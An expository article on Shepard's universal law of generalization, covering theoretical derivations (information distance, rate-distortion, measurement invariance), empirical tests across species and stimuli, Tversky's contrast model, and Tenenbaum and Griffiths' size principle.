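Shepard and Kannappan showed that a bird wouldn't need to compute integrals to generalise this way. They simulated a small network with 20 input units, one for each of 20 stimuli along a scale such as pitch. Above these were layers of hidden units. Units in higher layers responded to a wider range of stimuli, and so represented larger possible regions. The strength of the connections to these units fell exponentially with height. When the network received a reward for responding to the tenth stimulus, every active unit strengthened its link to the response. Another stimulus then produced the response to the extent that it activated the same units, and the response fell off exponentially with distance. After the network had learned ten responses in turn, with the boundaries between reward and no reward in the same places each time, its gradient for a new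 response fell more steeply at those boundaries. Experience had stretched the space there, though much more slowly than the network learned the responses themselves.

### Distance as the length of a program

Shepard's derivation requires items to be points in a space, and it's hard to see how something like the plot of *Hamlet* could be one. In *The generalized universal law of generalization* (2003), the cognitive scientist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi looked for a notion of distance that applies to anything a computer can represent. They took the distance between two items to depend on the length of the shortest computer program that turns one into the other.

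A photograph and its negative differ in as many pixels as possible, but a very short program, which swaps black and white, converts either into the other. The strings 01011 and 10001 differ in the first, second and fourth places, so one instruction to flip those digits works in both directions. Other pairs need a much longer program in one direction. A short program can turn any picture into a blank page by deleting everything, but a program that recovers the picture from the blank page has to contain the whole picture. Chater and Vitányi therefore combine the lengths of the two programs, either by adding them or by taking the longer. The longer length is approximately the length of the shortest single program that can translate both ways, which is called the *information distance*. This distance is universal in the sense that if any computable measure from a very broad class puts two items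 close together, information distance does too, to within a constant that doesn't depend on the items.

The exponential comes from a link between probabilities and codes. The most efficient code gives likelier events shorter codes, and an event of probability P takes about −log₂P binary digits, so an event with probability 1/8 takes three. Suppose a person shown item a sometimes gives the name of item b. A program can get from a to b by using a description of all her response probabilities, followed by the code for b. The shortest program can't be longer than this, which puts an upper limit on the probability of the confusion. For almost all items there is no shorter way, which gives a lower limit. The probability is therefore about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program from a to b. When we put this into Shepard's formula for g, the logarithm of generalisation falls in proportion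 to the sum of the program lengths from a to b and from b to a, so one more digit in each direction halves generalisation.

The theorem assumes little more than that the person's response probabilities are computable. But "about" allows for a constant factor, which can be as large as 2 to the power of the number of digits needed to describe all the response probabilities. If that description takes 1,000 digits, no more than a short paragraph of text, the factor could be 2^1000. The limits would then be too loose to constrain the shape of a curve through nine tones. The theorem also holds only for almost all items, and it describes what happens as items grow longer and more complex without limit.

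No one could calculate the distances exactly either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Chater and Vitányi accept this and defend the theory as an idealisation, like economists' treatment of people as perfect decision-makers. They also cite Jacob Feldman, who found in 2000 that people find a logical concept harder to learn the longer its shortest formula is. Finding that formula is intractable in general, but people seem to do something like it for simple concepts.

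### Perception with a limited capacity

*Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), by Chris Sims, starts from the senses instead. A sense organ and the nerves behind it can carry only so much information, so some errors are inevitable. Sims asked which errors a well-designed system would make if it had to keep the average harm from errors as low as its capacity allowed. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, deals with this problem.

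According to that theory, the best system perceives stimulus x as y with probability

q(y)e^(sL(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here L(x, y) is the cost of the mistake, q(y) is how often the system perceives y overall, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s is a negative number that depends on the capacity. The exponential reflects the trade-off between accuracy and information. In the best system, each extra unit of cost reduces the logarithm of an error's probability by the same amount, because otherwise the system could do better by making some errors more precisely and others less so. When we put these probabilities into Shepard's formula, q and Z cancel, just as a person's fondness for certain names does. If correct perceptions cost nothing and a mistake costs the same in both directions, what remains is

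g = e^(sL).

Generalisation therefore decays exponentially with the cost of an error, and with distance only if cost is proportional to distance. If cost grows with the square of the distance, as it does in many engineering applications, the result is a Gaussian curve, which has a rounded top. With s = −1, the exponential gives 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the Gaussian gives 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0001. Sims's theory does not explain why evolution should have made cost proportional to distance.

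Sims applied the theory to published experiments on tastes, colours, loudness, consonants and several other kinds of stimulus. In each he estimated the costs from people's confusions and found that generalisation followed the predicted curve almost exactly. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because costs that can take any value can make almost any pattern of confusions optimal, and Sims's costs, unlike Shepard's distances, don't have to fit on a single map.

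His further predictions are more informative, and he tested three of them. The first is that s should equal the slope of the curve that relates the system's information rate to the lowest average penalty for errors it can achieve. In 1955, George Miller and Patricia Nicely had asked people to identify consonants through six levels of noise. Assuming that noise reduces the information but leaves the penalties unchanged, Sims predicted, without adjusting any parameters, how steep the gradient would be at each level, and the predictions closely matched the data.

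The second concerns penalties that differ with the direction of the error. In an experiment on loudness that Sims reanalysed, people earned points for identifying tones and lost points for mistakes. In one condition, they lost more points for judging a tone too loud than too soft. The estimated penalties were symmetrical in the neutral condition and clearly lopsided in this one, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. However, people might simply have preferred to name softer tones when in doubt, without hearing anything differently.

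The third is about machines. Sims ran photographs through JPEG, a common method of compressing images, and treated each pixel that came out with a different brightness as a confusion. JPEG keeps broad patterns of light and dark more accurately than fine detail, so its inventors had in effect specified how much different errors matter. Plotted against squared error on that scale, the confusions again followed an exponential. Confusions can therefore follow such a curve without any inference about consequential regions, though this does not show which process produces the curve in pigeons.

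### Moving the zero

Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, thinks that all of these theories assume too much. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, argues that it shouldn't matter how we label a scale of perceived difference. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different units, yet they carry the same information about temperature. He therefore requires that adding a constant a to every distance should only multiply the response by some constant c(a):

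f(d + a) = c(a)f(d).

Among curves without jumps, only exponentials meet this requirement. Setting d to 0 shows that c(a) is f(a)/f(0). If generalisation is 1 at distance 0, then f(d + a) = f(d)f(a), so the value at distance 10 must be the square of the value at distance 5, and the value at distance 15 must be the cube of the value at distance 5. Frank also proves the converse, that any exponential meets the requirement. Changing the units so that every distance doubles only halves k.

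He extends the argument to the Gaussian. When a difference combines several underlying dimensions and no direction among them is special, he takes squared distance as the natural scale. An exponential function of squared distance is a Gaussian function of distance.

If we grant Frank's premise, he is right that the details of the other theories are unnecessary for explaining the exponential form. But the premise requires more than the freedom to relabel distances. If we add 10 to every distance d and call the result y, the straight-line gradient 1 − d/20 becomes 1.5 − y/20. The information is the same, but the new formula isn't a constant multiple of the old one, so the straight line fails Frank's test. The zero of a distance scale also isn't arbitrary, unlike the zero of the Celsius scale, because it marks the point where the two items are identical.

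The premise requires that 5 more units of distance remove the same fraction of generalisation wherever they are added. This is the exponential law, as Frank's converse confirms. His proof is useful because it identifies the property that any successful explanation must supply. In Shepard's derivation, the exponential prior supplies it. If the bird learned that the region stretched at least 10 units past its worm, it would be just as confident that the region went on for another 5 as it had been at first that the region stretched 5 past the worm. A bird that knew no region was longer than 20 would grow less confident the further it went, and its gradient would not be exponential. So the details of an explanation matter when we want to know why the property holds or when it should fail.

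Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, had already suggested that a simple diffusion process could produce both exponential and Gaussian gradients, without any assumptions about regions, programs or costs. Their proposal brings back something like Pavlov's idea of spreading excitation. In general, a brief pulse that diffuses along a line spreads into a Gaussian, while a steady source produces an exponential if what diffuses from it also leaks away at a constant rate.

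### Confusing two things and generalising between them

The theories are partly about different things. A person who gives one tone the name of another in an identification experiment has made a mistake, whereas Shepard's bird can see that a second worm is darker and eat it anyway without making one. In a preprint of their paper, Chater and Vitányi argue that Shepard's evidence concerns confusions like the one between tones, while his derivation answers the "much harder question" of why items that are close together tend to share properties. They offer their own theorem as an explanation of confusion, and leave open whether information distance can also explain generalisation.

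Their criticism is fair for the identification data, which can support Shepard's derivation only if people confuse names for the same reason that they extend consequences. The 1956 pigeon data fit the derivation better, because the pigeons pecked at lights they could tell from the training light, which a limit on the capacity of their eyes would not explain. Sims's theory, however, explains why noise should make the gradient for consonants shallower. Shepard's derivation does not address this effect, because noise changes what people hear, not how large they expect kinds to be.

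The shape of the curve may help to separate the two processes. Nosofsky (1988) reported that similarity in his identification and categorisation experiments followed a Gaussian, contrary to Shepard's law. Shepard suggested that the rounded top comes from stimuli that people have trouble telling apart. If what someone sees varies a little from moment to moment, very similar items will often look identical, which rounds off the sharp peak of an exponential. On this view, the exponential should appear most clearly when the items are easy to tell apart and people still have to decide how far to extend what they have learned.

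## How well does the law hold across species and kinds of stimulus?

Shepard's 1987 evidence for the law came from other people's experiments, some of them thirty years old. According to Chater and Vitányi, he used Guttman and Kalish's work with pigeons, along with experiments on how people respond to hues, how often they confuse circles of different sizes, and which consonants Miller and Nicely's listeners misheard.

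Morse code was a harder case, because it isn't obvious in what respects two patterns of dots and dashes differ. In 1974 Cunningham and Shepard analysed confusions between Morse signals without placing the signals in an ordinary space. Their method assumes only what must be true of any distance, for example that the direct route between two signals is never longer than a detour through a third. The confusions again fell off with distance roughly as the law predicts, which is some evidence that the law doesn't depend on the kind of space used to represent the stimuli.

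All these sets of stimuli were small, and most were simple. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, point out that even the richer stimuli Sims used came in sets of only ten to twenty. One reason is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so a set of 100 needs about 10,000 judgments.

### Could the map have come out wrong?

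The scaling program favours curves that fall steadily, but not convex ones in particular. A critic can still question how much freedom the program has to move the points until they form a tidy curve.

Donald Blough, in *Experimental Measurement*, notes that pigeons trained at several different wavelengths all had rather flat gradients near 570 nanometres. That is why Shepard's rescaling of 1965, which mainly squeezed this part of the scale, worked for all of them. It would have failed if the gradients near 570 had been flat for birds trained at 550 nanometres but steep for birds trained at 600, because no single change to the scale would have suited both groups.

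Blough also describes a demonstration with the airline distances between fifteen or more American cities. Someone distorts the distances, say by squaring them, and gives them to the program, which uses only their order. The program still puts the cities in the right places and recovers the distortion. This is reassuring, but the cities do lie on a map. When items don't, the program returns a map anyway, and the only sign of the problem is a high stress value.

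In Blough's own experiment, pigeons saw 32 shapes on a screen, 31 of them identical, and had to peck the odd one out. The shapes came in 16 kinds, which varied in the size of a block and the width of a U, giving 240 combinations of target and background. The birds' search speeds produced a map of the shapes with one dimension for the block and one for the U. The chance of detecting the target at any moment had an approximately exponential relation to its similarity to the other shapes. City-block distance fitted slightly better than Euclidean, as Shepard would expect if pigeons can attend to the block and the U separately.

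Animals often don't use all the dimensions in such a map. *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations* (Lea and Wills, 2008) describes an experiment in which chickens had to tell apart pictures that differed in five ways, all equally useful. The birds soon chose almost entirely by hue, though they could learn to use any of the five dimensions when it was the only cue. A map built from one task may therefore predict behaviour poorly in another task where the animal attends to something else. A defender of the law can always redraw the map to fit the new results, but this makes the law harder to test.

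### Distances from another source

A better test determines the distances independently of the responses they are supposed to explain. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, did this with bees that had learned to find a target near a landmark. He then moved the target and measured how the bees' responses declined.

In *Spatial generalization in honeybees confirms Shepard's law*, Cheng took his scale from an existing model of how bees use landmarks. The scale adds three mismatches between the view from the new place and the view from the old one, weighting the error in compass direction by 0.25 and the errors in the landmark's apparent height and width by 0.375 each. If the landmark is 8 degrees off in direction and looks 4 degrees too tall and 2 degrees too wide, the total mismatch is 0.25 × 8 + 0.375 × 4 + 0.375 × 2 = 4.25. On this scale,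 the bees' gradients were exponential, both when the distance to the landmark changed and when the direction did.

Cheng's results with bees are the cleanest support for the law from any animal, because Cheng didn't choose the scale to make the gradients fit it. They do depend on the landmark model, since a different model would stretch the axis differently. Bees are only distantly related to pigeons and people, and Cheng suggests that the structure of the world has shaped cognition in similar ways in diverse animals, which is also Shepard's explanation.

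In a more recent study, *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Clapper, Appel and Alvarez asked people to make up labels for unfamiliar objects, without feedback. The probability that someone gave two objects the same label declined exponentially with how dissimilar the objects were. Since people were grouping the objects and not trying to identify them, the result is hard to explain as mistaking one object for another.

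Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, studied 151 pairs of people describing tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. Partners first described 20 figures separately. They then played a game with ten other figures, in which one partner described a figure until the other could pick it out, and the pair gradually settled on short names. Afterwards they described the first 20 again. The more a figure looked like one from the game, the more its new description resembled that figure's name, and the relationship was convex. Ji and colleagues measured how alike two figures looked with an image-recognition model trained on tangrams, so the distances didn't come from the participants' descriptions. A quadratic curve predicted the data best, followed by an exponential, and a straight line was clearly worse.

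The image model's distances are independent, but their scale need not match what people see, and stretching it would change the shape of the curve. Ji and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were, so the vertical axis has the same problem. Their result is good evidence that generalisation declines gradually with visual difference, but much weaker evidence for any particular curve. Cheng's scale might not match what bees perceive either, but it at least came from a theory about bees.

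### Six hundred thousand judgments

Marjieh and colleagues ran by far the largest test. They used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, and two kinds of judgment. The first was a set of 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the second, they recruited 2,406 people online, who gave 390,819 ratings of how likely it was that one animal, fruit or vegetable had a certain enzyme if another had it. The enzyme was made up, so nobody could rely on knowledge of biology.

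They adjusted the enzyme ratings for differences in how people used the scale, and used Shepard's formula to convert them into similarities. They then built a map for each set of judgments. Four dimensions were the fewest that brought the stress of every map below 0.2, a common limit for an acceptable fit. They fitted four curves to the relation between distance and judgment: a straight line, an exponential, a quadratic, and a flexible curve made of many joined pieces. The table gives the percentage of the variance in the judgments that each curve explained. The last column gives the correlation between the average ratings from two random halves of the data.

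| Judgment | Straight line | Exponential | Quadratic | Flexible curve | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 78 | 85 | 85 | 86 | 0.89 |
| Similarity, fruits | 44 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 0.59 |
| Similarity, vegetables | 51 | 65 | 63 | 65 | 0.64 |
| Generalisation, animals | 50 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0.58 |
| Generalisation, fruits | 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0.42 |
| Generalisation, vegetables | 18 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 0.19 |

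The exponential fit better than the straight line in all six cases. The quadratic fit nearly as well as the exponential, and although it could have curved either way, it was convex every time. The flexible curve could have taken almost any shape, including a Gaussian, but it never explained even one percentage point more than the exponential. This is a strong result, but very similar pairs were rare in these pictures, so the data are least informative near the learned item, where an exponential and a Gaussian differ most.

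The low figures for generalisation understate how well the law fits, because no curve can predict the noise in people's ratings. People disagreed so much about which vegetables share an enzyme that one half of the ratings hardly predicted the other half. After correcting for this noise, Marjieh and colleagues put the average correlation between the exponential and the data at 0.96. The correction is reasonable, but they had built the maps from the same judgments, so the points may have shifted a little to fit the noise as well. The shift can't have been large, since 120 images in four dimensions have only 480 coordinates and there were 7,140 pairs to fit.

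A more troubling result is that the straight line explained only about two percentage points less than the exponential on the enzyme question, which measures generalisation, the subject of the law. On similarity, it explained 7 to 14 points less. The evidence that the curve is convex is therefore much stronger for judgments of similarity than for generalisation.

The fitted exponentials also had an extra term that Shepard's law lacks, a floor towards which the curve falls. For generalisation among vegetables the curve was

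g(d) = 0.604e^(−2.916d) + 0.378.

The fitted curve for vegetables gives generalisation of 0.98 at distance 0, 0.52 at distance 0.5 and 0.41 at distance 1. Generalisation falls by 47 per cent over the first half unit and by only 21 per cent over the second, whereas under the law the two percentages would be equal. Marjieh and colleagues confirmed an exponential approach to a floor, which for vegetables is high, at 0.378. People may have thought that any two vegetables have a fair chance of sharing an enzyme. The height of the floor also depends partly on how Marjieh and colleagues converted the ratings, so 0.378 isn't literally a probability.

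Judgments of similarity and generalisation were related but not the same. Across pairs of pictures, they correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise again explains some of the decline. A standard correction, based on the agreement between halves, would raise the figures to roughly 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72. These are still below 1, so people may weigh a vegetable's features differently when they think about its enzymes. Marjieh and colleagues add that all their participants lived in the United States, and that another invented property might have prompted a different kind of reasoning.

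Similar curves can also be hard to tell apart statistically. Chater and Vitányi warn that standard methods sometimes favour a more flexible family of curves even when a simpler one produced the data. Newer methods correct for this, but Chater and Vitányi knew of nobody who had applied them to confusion data. The evidence that generalisation gradients are convex is stronger than the evidence that they are exponential.

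### Rounded tops

Even the convex shape has exceptions. Nosofsky's Gaussian curves, for example, are rounded at the top and convex only farther out. Shepard attributed the rounding to perceptual noise, and in 1989 Daniel Ennis worked out how such noise would combine with an exponential curve.

Suppose, for example, that generalisation is e^(−d), but the difference someone perceives varies between occasions around the true one, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The table gives the average generalisation at several distances, scaled to 1 at distance 0, beside a pure exponential and a Gaussian that matches the averaged curve at distance 1.

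| True distance | Exponential | Exponential with noise | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The noisy exponential and the Gaussian are almost the same up to distance 2. Beyond that, the noisy exponential again falls by about 63 per cent with every unit, as the pure exponential does, while the Gaussian falls by a larger share with each further unit. Shepard's reply is therefore best checked in the tail, but responses there are few, and it takes a great many to tell 0.06 from 0.02.

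Exceptions also appear outside identification experiments with people. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed studies of insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They agree with Shepard that generalisation is much the same across species, senses and the purposes of behaviour, whether the response is learned or inherited. But they concluded that Gaussians describe the gradients better than exponentials when the stimuli differ in kind, as colours do, rather than in strength.

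A better map of the colours wouldn't turn these bell-shaped curves into exponentials, because stretching the axis can't put a sharp point on a rounded top. If an animal responds almost as much to a colour slightly different from the trained one, relabelling that difference as somewhat larger doesn't change the response. Only an unlimited stretch at exactly the trained colour would produce a point, and the same scale has to work for every training colour. The best remaining defence of the law is that noise in the animal's perception rounds the peak, which is a fair explanation as long as the rounding is no wider than the animal's uncertainty about what it sees.

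Noise doesn't reconcile the law with results for stimuli that differ in strength, such as louder sounds or brighter lights. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that the response often keeps rising with intensity, so that animals respond considerably more to some new stimuli than to the familiar one. Under Shepard's law no stimulus can produce a stronger response than the learned one, so no map can fit these results. Perhaps an animal trained with a sound also learns that silence brings nothing, and so responds more to sounds further from silence. In that case these gradients belong with peak shift, where the training makes the contrast explicit.

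### Peaks in the wrong place

Kenneth Spence, a follower of Hull, proposed a theory in 1937 that can explain peak shift, in which the peak of responding moves away from the unrewarded colour. According to the theory, the rewarded stimulus produces a gradient of approach, the unrewarded one produces a gradient of avoidance, and the animal responds to the difference between them.

Whether Spence's account explains peak shift depends on the shape of the gradients. Suppose the rewarded colour is at 0, the unrewarded one is at 1, and avoidance is half as strong as approach. If both gradients are Gaussian (e^(−d²/2)), the net response is 0.70 at the rewarded colour and 0.74 a quarter of a unit further from the unrewarded one, so the peak moves. If both are exponential (e^(−d)), the net responses at those points are 0.82 and 0.64, so the peak stays at the rewarded colour. Moving away from both colours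 shrinks both exponentials by the same fraction, so their difference shrinks too. A much steeper avoidance gradient could change this, but Spence's account explains peak shift most easily if gradients have rounded tops, whether or not noise caused the rounding.

*Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus* compared Gaussian and exponential generalisation curves in people, using a model of this type with separate widths for approach and avoidance. The Gaussian version fitted the participants' choices better, scoring 9,586 against 9,692 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to the whole group, so the result describes the average participant.

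People can also produce a shifted peak by reasoning. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* reports the rules that participants afterwards said they had followed. The 59 who had followed a rule of the form "the larger, the more likely" expected the outcome most for stimuli larger than the one that had signalled it. Another 33 had gone by similarity, and seven had no rule. The arrangement of the training matters too. In the first experiment of *When time matters*, the trained colour lay between two non-signalling colours, one greener and one bluer. Expectation peaked at the trained colour and declined in both directions, as one would expect if the two contrasts pushed the peak in opposite directions.

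The most recent test, *Is Generalization General?* (July 2026), suggests that the shape of the curve also depends on the question. Jessica Lee, Andy Wills and René Schlegelmilch invented minerals, shown as grey squares in eight shades, and taught people that one shade went with the label "Agog" and another didn't. Some people learned to predict what a mineral would lead to, and others learned which category it belonged to. Everyone then judged all eight shades.

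Among the 265 people whose curves Lee and colleagues could classify with confidence, only 34 produced a bell shape that fell away beyond the trained shade. The rest kept giving high ratings to more extreme shades. Bell shapes were about 20 percentage points more common when the question was only about Agog than when people had to weigh Agog against the alternative. When the questions were the same, learning by prediction and learning by category gave largely similar curves, which Lee and colleagues take as support for Shepard's general idea. A second experiment, with 245 people, found differences, which they attribute to people treating categories, but not outcomes, as mutually exclusive.

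Neither experiment can refute the exponential law, because Shepard stated it for a single learned item with no contrast. But outside the laboratory, people and animals rarely learn about one thing in isolation, and the law alone doesn't predict how they will respond after learning about two.

Averages over mixed groups like these can also mislead. If each person generalises fully up to some distance and not at all beyond it, and these cut-offs are exponentially distributed across people, the group's average will be a perfect exponential even though no individual's generalisation declines gradually. Marjieh and colleagues averaged about nine people's ratings for each pair of pictures, so their curves describe a population, and some individuals may follow a different rule.

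## How do people generalise from several examples, or among things that are not points in a space?

Shepard's law describes generalisation from one learned item to another, and it applies only to items that scaling can place on a map. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn from several examples. They also generalise among countries, illnesses or whole numbers, which have no obvious position in a space of a few dimensions. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that distance is the wrong model of similarity for many such things. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths later extended Shepard's reasoning about consequential regions to cover several examples and items that cannot be placed on a map.

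### Is similarity a distance?

Every distance obeys three rules. The distance from an item to itself is zero, and no distance is smaller. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly, a rule called the *triangle inequality*. Tversky (1977) questioned all three in *Features of Similarity*.

His best evidence is against symmetry. Of 69 students in Israel, 66 preferred the statement that North Korea is similar to China, and only 3 preferred the reverse. This might be only a habit of speech, so he also asked two groups of 77 students to rate 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were reliably higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

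People can also mistake one thing for another more often than the reverse. Shepard's formula for turning confusions into generalisation gives the same value in both directions, so it removes any real asymmetry along with people's preference for certain names. Tversky and Yoav Cohen therefore ran an experiment in which people didn't name anything. They flashed two letters one after the other, and people said whether the letters were the same. One letter was a standard that people knew in advance. People wrongly said "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

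Tversky had only an example against the triangle inequality, adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar. Suppose the distance from Jamaica to Cuba is 2, from Cuba to Russia 3, and from Jamaica to Russia 9. The detour through Cuba is then shorter than the direct route, which violates the inequality. But adding 4 to each distance gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy the inequality and keep the same order. Tversky accepted that such examples don't strictly refute the triangle inequality. However, adding a large constant makes everything almost equally far from everything else, and a map then needs many dimensions.

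### The contrast model

Tversky proposed describing each thing by a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the non-negative numbers θ, α and β determine how much each set counts. Tversky called this the *contrast model*. He showed that it follows from several assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity, such as that adding a shared feature or removing a distinctive one makes two things more alike.

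The model allows asymmetry if people attend more to the thing they are asked about than to the thing they compare it with, so that α is larger than β. Suppose someone knows four features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and five that only China has. Suppose also that all ten are equally salient. With θ at 1, α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.8 − 1, or 2.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.2, or −0.2. If α and β were equal, the order would make no difference.

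In the same paper Tversky gave a *ratio model*, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1. Let s be the salience of the features that a and b share, p the salience of those that only a has, and q the salience of those that only b has. The similarity of a to b is then

s / (s + αp + βq).

With the same numbers, North Korea scores 0.69 for its similarity to China and China scores 0.49 for its similarity to North Korea.

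The weights can also depend on the question. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70 per cent chose the two Germanies. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. This result can occur if shared features count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference. A single distance measure can't explain it, because the Germanies would have to be both closer together and further apart than Ceylon and Nepal.

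How similar two countries seem also depends on the other countries people can choose from. When people had to say whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most like Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. Tversky's explanation was that people group the countries they see and then give more weight to the features behind the grouping. Part of the change may have come simply from people who wanted a Scandinavian country choosing Norway instead of Sweden. Norway's share was 26 per cent, so the Scandinavian total fell only from 49 to 40 per cent. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) examined this kind of substitution and reported two preregistered replications of Tversky's effect.

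A defender of distance models can reply that a new question or a new set of alternatives changes which dimensions count, and so changes the map. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, objects that the added weights, not the distance, would then explain the asymmetry. The objection is fair, but the contrast model also gets its asymmetry from weights, which Tversky chose after making a reasonable guess about attention. The contrast model is even more flexible than a distance model, because it doesn't specify what counts as a feature. *On the similarity of features* argues, as Goodman would have, that people pick out features by judging similarity, so features can't be defined beforehand and independently of context.

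### Several examples

Tenenbaum and Griffiths started from Shepard's question instead of from ratings. Imagine a doctor who wants to know which levels of a hormone are healthy, on a scale from 0 to 100. She has examined one healthy patient, whose level was 60. Her hypotheses are all the intervals that might be the healthy range. In general, a hypothesis h is any set of things that might be exactly the set C with the property. After seeing the examples X, the learner's probability that a new item y has the property is the total probability of the hypotheses that include y:

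P(y ∈ C | X) = Σ P(h | X), summed over every h that contains y.

By Bayes' rule, P(h | X), the probability of hypothesis h given examples X, is proportional to the prior probability of h multiplied by the probability of seeing X if h is true. That last probability, the *likelihood*, depends on how the examples came about.

Under *weak sampling*, the choice of example has nothing to do with the property. Perhaps the doctor picked a patient for some unrelated reason and he turned out to be healthy. His level rules out the intervals that don't include 60, and it leaves the rest as plausible relative to each other as they were before. Shepard assumed weak sampling. Under *strong sampling*, the examples are random members of the set itself, as when the doctor draws patients from a register of healthy people. If the set has size |h|, each member then has a probability of 1/|h| of turning up, and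 n independent examples have the likelihood

1/|h|^n.

Small hypotheses therefore become more probable relative to large ones with every example that fits both. Tenenbaum and Griffiths called this the *size principle*. It holds because, if healthy levels ran from 20 to 90, it would be a strange coincidence for three randomly chosen healthy people to all fall between 58 and 60.

To see how strong the effect is, compare the smallest interval that covers all the examples, h₀, with one that is longer by d units. The likelihood of the longer interval, divided by that of the shorter one, is

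1/(1 + d/|h₀|)^n.

Let d be 10. If three patients have levels of 30, 50 and 60, the span is 30 and the ratio is 0.42, so the longer interval is still plausible. If their levels are 58, 59 and 60, the span is 2 and the ratio is 0.005. Under weak sampling, the ratio is 1 in both cases.

Turning these ratios into probabilities also requires the doctor's prior. Suppose she has no idea how wide the healthy range is, and thinks its width as likely to be between 1 and 2 units as between 10 and 20. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the probability that a level d units beyond the nearest example is healthy is 1/(1 + d/r)^(n − 1), where n is the number of examples and r is their span. The table applies this formula to a new patient with a level of 70.

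| Healthy levels seen | Span | Probability that 70 is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 60 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 52, 57, 60 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 58, 59, 60 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 52, 60 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 52, 55, 57, 60 | 8 | 0.09 |

People generalise more widely when examples are more varied, and more narrowly when they see more examples within the same span. An *exemplar model*, in which people judge a new item by adding up its similarity to each stored example, has trouble explaining the narrowing. Each further example between 52 and 60 adds to the total similarity for 70, so the total goes up. Such a model can make its gradients steeper as examples accumulate, but its structure doesn't require this.

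### When the nearest number is not the best bet

The hypotheses don't have to be intervals. In Tenenbaum's *number game*, a computer picks a concept over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, such as "even numbers" or "powers of two", and shows a random example of it. If the example is 60, then 50 is a much better guess than 51 for another number that fits the concept, whereas for the doctor 51 is slightly better because it is closer to 60.

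Tenenbaum and Griffiths illustrated this with 33 equally probable concepts. Seven of them include 60: the even numbers, the multiples of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and all numbers below 100. The size principle gives each a weight of one divided by its size, so the ten multiples of ten get 1/10 and the fifty even numbers get 1/50. Four of the seven also include 50, and they carry 58 per cent of the total weight. Only two include 51, the multiples of three and the numbers below 100, and they carry 13 per cent. The concepts that include 80 carry 70 per cent, though 80 is 20 away from 60.

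More examples quickly sharpen the judgement. The probability of "multiples of ten" is 0.32 after 60 alone and 0.94 after 60, 80, 10 and 30. "Even numbers" also fits all four examples, but it contains five times as many numbers, so its likelihood after four examples is 5⁴, or 625, times smaller.

This calculation is a special case of Tversky's ratio model. If we treat each hypothesis as a feature, the hypotheses that include both 60 and 50 are the features the two numbers share, and those that include 60 but not 50 are distinctive features of 60. The probability of generalising from 60 to 50 is the weight of the shared features divided by the weight of all the features of 60, which is the ratio model with the known item's distinctive features counted in full and the new item's ignored. Generalisation can therefore be asymmetrical. Every concept on the list that includes 50 also includes 60,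 so a learner who starts from 50 should be certain that the concept includes 60, while a learner who starts from 60 should give 50 a probability of only 58 per cent.

### Do people follow the size principle?

If similarity depends on shared features and people follow the size principle, features that belong to few things should count for more. Tversky had already used a weight of this kind. He asked 40 people to list the features of twelve vehicles and 48 others to rate how similar the vehicles were. A simple count of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he weighted features by how many people had listed them and gave less weight to shared features that more of the vehicles had. He made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much the weighting for rarity contributed.

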